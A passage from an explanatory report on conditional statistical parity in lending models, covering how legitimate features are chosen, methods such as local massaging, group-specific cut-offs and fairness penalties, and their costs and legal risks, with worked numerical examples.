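Where the law doesn't specify features, the people who build the model usually make the first choice, and they may choose features because the data is easy to get. Svea Ekonomi, for example, granted credit during online purchases, when it is hard to ask customers for details of their finances. It could easily get their sex, age, language and address.

A second team often checks a model before the lender uses it. These validators can run the statistical checks described earlier, but they can't tell from the data whether a career break is a fair reason to refuse a loan. Unless someone with legal responsibility answers that question, the lender keeps using the developers' list of legitimate features.

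Advice for developers can also lead them to choose lists of legitimate features that make gaps disappear. Sargeant and Magnusson recommend that if a gap remains among similar applicants, developers should consider whether it is legitimate, add further legitimate features or, if necessary, not use the model. Adding features is sound only if a relevant one was missing.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues say that courts or specialists should choose which feature to hold equal. They had no expert to ask, so they chose the feature themselves, guided by how strongly it correlated with both the protected attribute and the outcome, and called the choice arbitrary. This criterion does not exclude proxies for the protected attribute.

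The software tools described earlier also leave the choice to the user. Wachter and colleagues warn that developers may end up setting the limits of acceptable inequality by default. They concede that their own proposal could add to this power, because without new regulation only the companies that run the systems will have the data and skill to produce the statistics.

Customers would find it hard to challenge these choices. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that even people who know an algorithm refused them would struggle to discover whether it discriminates. If a lender refuses to provide relevant information, European courts can count the refusal towards a presumption of discrimination, which shifts the burden of proof to the lender. This gives lenders a reason to record why they accepted each feature,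 but it helps only applicants who already suspect enough to bring a case.

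## Can a lending model be made to satisfy the criterion, and at what cost?

Once the legitimate features are chosen, a lender can satisfy conditional statistical parity by building a model from them alone. Women and men with the same legitimate features then get the same score, but the model loses most of its information. In *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, researchers at J.P. Morgan and Johns Hopkins University tried this on a survey of drug use, with education as the legitimate feature. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.85 to 0.60, where random guessing would score 0.5.

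Other methods keep the remaining features and close the gap by changing the training data, the cut-offs or the model.

### Changing the training data

Žliobaitė and colleagues designed local massaging for models that learn from past approvals and refusals. The analyst sorts the records into strata and sets each stratum's target approval rate midway between the men's rate and the women's. Within each stratum, a preliminary model ranks the men and the women separately by their estimated chance of approval. The analyst then changes the labels of borderline people until both groups reach the target.

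Suppose ten men and ten women apply for small loans, and the lender approves seven men and three women. To bring both approval rates to the 50% target, the analyst changes 10 × |0.7 − 0.5| = 2 labels among the men and 10 × |0.3 − 0.5| = 2 among the women.

| Rank within own group | Men, old label | Men, new label | Women, old label | Women, new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
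| 4 and 5 | Approved | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| 6 and 7 | Approved | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 8 to 10 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The method relabels borderline cases because a small bonus for men and a small penalty for women would have altered only those decisions. The analyst then trains the lending model on the new labels. The model may not reproduce the equal rates, so its decisions need checking too.

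A related method, local preferential sampling, keeps the labels but changes how often each record appears. In the example, the analyst would delete the approved men at ranks 6 and 7 and duplicate the refused men at ranks 8 and 9, which leaves five approvals and five refusals. For the women, the analyst would delete the refusals at ranks 4 and 5 and duplicate the approvals at ranks 2 and 3. The paper's pseudocode halves the number of records deleted and duplicated, which would leave approval rates of 60% for men and 40% for women, so anyone who implements it should check the resulting rates.

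Žliobaitė and colleagues tested both methods on American and Dutch census records. On the American data, the conditional gap fell to nearly zero for almost every legitimate feature they tried. The methods did less well on the Dutch data, where the other features are less closely related to sex. Accuracy fell by at most 5%. The researchers measured accuracy against the original, biased labels, so part of that loss came from the model no longer reproducing the bias.

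Local massaging suits a model trained on loan officers' decisions, but most credit scoring models are trained on repayment records. If an analyst changed the label of a man who had repaid to "defaulted", the new label would be false, and the model would overestimate the risk of lending to men like him.

### How equal overall rates reverse the conditional gap

An older form of massaging ignores strata and changes labels until the two groups' overall rates are equal. On the American data, this brought the raw gap to zero but reversed the gap among people with the same marital status, giving women the advantage. On the Dutch data, the same happened among people with the same level of education.

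The reversal follows from splitting the raw gap into an explained part and a remainder, D_all = D_expl + D_bad. For the biased lender in the earlier loan example, this is 22 = 12 + 10. New labels don't change which loans people asked for, so the explained part stays near 12 points. If D_all falls to zero, D_bad has to be about −12, which means the unexplained gap goes from 10 points against women to about 12 points against men.

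The reversal is largest when the legitimate feature explains most of the raw gap. In the American data, the features that did this were marital status and "relationship", and it is doubtful that either is a fair explanation for a difference in income.

### The most profitable rule that meets the criterion

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a decision maker who must satisfy the criterion best serves their goal by setting a separate cut-off for each combination of group and legitimate features. With two sexes and six strata, that can mean twelve cut-offs.

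Their theorem is about bail, but the reasoning carries over to loans. Take the lender from the first section, which earns 100 euros on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 900 on a default. If p is the applicant's chance of repaying, the expected profit from an approval is

100p − 900(1 − p) = 1,000 × (p − 0.9).

Without a fairness requirement, the lender should approve everybody above 0.9. Under conditional statistical parity, it must approve the same share of women and men in each stratum. Whatever that share is, the lender earns most by approving the safest applicants in each group, so each group gets its own cut-off. If the women and men in a stratum differ in risk, their cut-offs will differ.

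Suppose a stratum contains 1,000 men, whose chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0.80 to 1.00, and 1,000 women, whose chances run from 0.76 to 0.96.

| | One cut-off | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for men | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for women | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Men approved | 500 | 400 |
| Women approved | 300 | 400 |
| Expected defaults, men | 25 | 16 |
| Expected defaults, women | 21 | 32 |
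| Expected profit | €34,000 | €32,000 |

Parity costs this lender 2,000 euros, or about 6% of its profit. It turns down 100 men who would have earned it an average of 10 euros each and accepts 100 women on whom it expects to lose an average of 10 euros each. As a result, 11 more women default.

At the most profitable solution, the average of the two cut-offs, weighted by group size, equals 0.9, so the smaller group's cut-off moves further from 0.9 than the larger group's. If there were nine men for every woman, the cut-offs would be 0.904 for men and 0.864 for women.

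Getting close to parity is much cheaper than reaching it. If the lender only has to narrow the gap from 20 points to 10, the cut-offs become 0.91 and 0.89 and the cost falls to 500 euros. Closing the second half of the gap costs three times as much as closing the first, because the lender has to move further from its preferred cut-off. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a relaxed form of conditional parity that allows a bounded disparity in prices. A lender could set a similar tolerance for approvals.

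Local massaging doesn't generally find the most profitable rule, even if the analyst starts from the best single cut-off. In this example, the midpoint of 50% and 30% is the best common rate only because the groups are the same size and their risks are evenly spread.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the loss from satisfying the criterion in 2017, using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each rule had to detain 30% of them. The only legitimate feature was the number of prior convictions, grouped into four bands.

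| Requirement | Estimated increase in violent crime | Detainees whom the unconstrained rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |

These historical figures from criminal justice don't predict a bank's losses. They also depend on the conditioning set. If the researchers had accepted every input as legitimate, the requirement would have changed nothing and so made no outcome worse.

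### Adding a penalty during training

A lender could train a separate model for each stratum and equalise approval rates in each, but small strata hold too few records to train a good model. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness* instead trains one model on all the data and minimises

average prediction error + λ × conditional disparity.

The number λ sets how much accuracy the model loses to reduce the disparity. Setting λ = 0 produces the ordinary model.

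The paper's simpler version, FairLeap, measures the Wasserstein distance, described earlier, between women's and men's scores in each stratum and averages the results. An older penalty from 2020, called DCFR, instead measures how much the model's internal summary of an applicant reveals about the person's group. DCFR can miss a large gap when one group is rare because, for yes-or-no decisions, it equals the gap in approval rates multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the applicants. A 20-point gap gives a penalty of 0.05 when the groups are the same size but less than 0.01 when one makes up 5% of the applicants.

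FairBiT, the more elaborate version, pairs women with men and adds up the differences between their scores. It adds an extra amount to the total for pairs from different strata, so it avoids those pairs where it can. The method works perfectly if women and men ask for the same mix of loan sizes. But if 80% of the women and 20% of the men ask for large loans, at least 60% of the women must be paired with men who ask for small ones. The penalty then pulls the scores in these pairs together, although the criterion allows them to differ.

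The researchers tested both versions on four datasets, none of them about lending:

| Data | What the model predicts | Legitimate feature | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | Cannabis use | Education | Gender |
| Adult census records | Income above $50,000 | Occupation | Sex |
| Law-school records | First-year grades | Admission test score | Gender |
| American communities | Violent crime rate | Median income | Share of Black residents |

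*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* reports that FairBiT and FairLeap usually offered better trade-offs between accuracy and conditional parity than the other methods. On the drug data, FairBiT cut the average distance between women's and men's scores within education levels by 78%, while AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.84. A stronger penalty cut the distance by 94% and lowered AUC to 0.81.

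On the law-school data, strengthening FairBiT's penalty beyond a certain point lowered the quantity it penalizes but raised the average distance within strata by about half. This may be due to pairs from different strata. FairLeap avoids this problem and trains faster, taking under ten minutes on the law-school data compared with about two hours for FairBiT.

Neither version needs an applicant's sex as an input when the lender makes a decision. During training, a separate team can calculate the penalty so that the model's developers never see applicants' sex.

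A lender may not need to equalise whole distributions of scores. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires equality only at chosen quantiles or cut-offs, and notes that lending audits commonly focus on approval rates at the cut-offs lenders use. Its method targets statistical parity, but if the same idea were applied within strata, a lender would not have to equalise scores that never affect a decision.

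### Giving every applicant the same value

Hurlin and colleagues keep the trained model and change its inputs. The analyst gives every applicant the same value for one feature and runs the model again. If the fairness test no longer rejects parity, the change is a possible fix. After trying every feature and value, the analyst keeps the fix with the highest accuracy or the lowest cost. This can work because a model may infer sex from a combination of features, such as income, sector and employment history, and holding one of them constant disrupts that inference.

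A demonstration of the method on the German credit data is useful only as an illustration because the data's sex labels are faulty. A decision tree failed the test for statistical parity, with a p-value of 0.02. Recording every applicant as having no telephone raised the p-value to 0.52 and reduced AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833. The altered model also passed the test for conditional statistical parity.

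Retraining the tree without a feature worked less well. The tree still failed the statistical parity test without credit history, loan purpose or savings, probably because other features carried similar information. Removing the applicant's bank account status reduced AUC to 0.67.

An analyst who tries many features and values until a test stops rejecting parity may find a fix that passes only by chance, so the fix needs checking on new applicants. Hurlin and colleagues had created the failing tree by slightly changing the settings of another tree, which passed both tests and had a higher AUC (0.887), so using that tree would have been an easier solution. Before altering a model, a lender should check whether an equally accurate one already has a smaller gap.

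### What does parity cost a lender?

Hurlin and colleagues calculate a misclassification cost that gives the share of bad risks approved twice as much weight as the share of good risks refused. They also vary the weight on approved bad risks from 2 to 50. Averaged over twelve possible fixes for the German tree, the cost rose by 11.5% to 14.5%. But giving everybody the same loan purpose lowered it by 8.7%. A fairness requirement can't lower the cost below the minimum achievable, so the original tree's cost was above that minimum.

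On the Taiwanese credit card data, one fix for a model that failed statistical parity raised the cost by about 3%. The model had already passed the test for conditional statistical parity, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of meeting that criterion.

Most other evidence from lending also concerns different criteria. Hurlin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, which found that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable extent while keeping profits relatively high. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) trained models to satisfy statistical parity, equalised odds or equal precision (approved women and men repay equally often). The models came much closer to parity with no material loss of predictive performance.

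This result is encouraging, but the women and men in the data had similar default rates and credit scores, so parity required little trade-off. The trade-off is greater when groups differ in risk, as in the worked example. The study also found that women the models rejected still had to make greater changes than rejected men to gain approval later, a difference that comparing approval rates doesn't show.

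### Would separate cut-offs be lawful?

With cut-offs of 92% for men and 88% for women, the lender refuses a man with a 91% chance of repaying and approves a woman with an 89% chance. The man can object that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect American courts to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test, to bail rules that set different cut-offs by race. That test applies to governments, not private lenders. But a lender that sets different cut-offs for women and men takes a serious legal risk under both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and European law, whatever its motive.

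FairLeap and FairBiT partly answer this objection, because a lender can use sex during training and then apply the same formula and cut-off to every applicant. Fixing one feature for everybody has the same advantage. The man at 91% can no longer object that men face a higher cut-off. He could still argue that the lender chose its formula because of its effect on each sex, which is the concern the CFPB raised about the effects test. A common formula may also reduce the lender's profit, since the most profitable rule under the criterion generally depends on the applicant's group.

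Better information can reduce some of this conflict. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend collecting more data to reduce errors in the risk estimates while keeping a single cut-off. This helps creditworthy people who looked risky in the old data, but it doesn't guarantee equal approval rates within strata.

### When the raw gap stays or grows

A lender may satisfy conditional statistical parity and still approve far fewer women than men, since parity within strata usually conflicts with parity overall. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that, unlike the other criteria they study, this criterion doesn't necessarily reduce disparities.

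Correcting the biased lender in the earlier example reduces its raw gap from 22 points to 12. If most women had asked for small loans and most men for large ones, the same correction would have widened the raw gap in women's favour from 2 points to 12.

Defenders of the criterion can reply that it is meant to leave the explained part of the gap in place. They can say that anyone who finds the remaining gap unfair should challenge the conditioning set, or ask whether the lender is stricter about large loans than the risk justifies. This is a good reply if someone has the power to make those challenges. Otherwise, a lender can present parity within strata as settling the question.

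A lender can also satisfy the criterion without helping anyone. The biased lender could lower men's approval rates to the women's level, 15% for large loans and 35% for small ones, refusing 100 more men and approving no more women. An auditor should therefore check how many people in each group gained or lost approval.

### Parity on one list, a gap on another

Suppose 100 men and 100 women ask for small loans, and the lender approves 80% of applicants with a good credit history and 30% of those with a poor one. It satisfies the criterion if credit history is in L. More men have good histories, however, so if L contains only the requested amount, the lender has a 20-point gap. It now adjusts its cut-offs to remove that gap:

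| Credit history | Men who applied | Women who applied | Approval rate before, both sexes | Men's rate after | Women's rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 40 | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Poor | 20 | 60 | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| All small loans | 100 | 100 | 70% of men, 50% of women | 60% | 60% |

Women and men who ask for small loans now have the same approval rate, but men are approved 20 percentage points less often than women with the same credit history. With these applicants, no algorithm can satisfy both versions of the criterion unless it approves people with good and poor histories at the same rate, which means ignoring a feature that predicts repayment.

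*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* specifies the list of legitimate factors in advance, the safeguard described earlier, but people who would have chosen a different list will still see a gap. Before changing its model, a lender should calculate the effect on the gap under each list that has serious support. If the change closes one gap and opens another, whoever has authority over the list must decide which comparison matters more.
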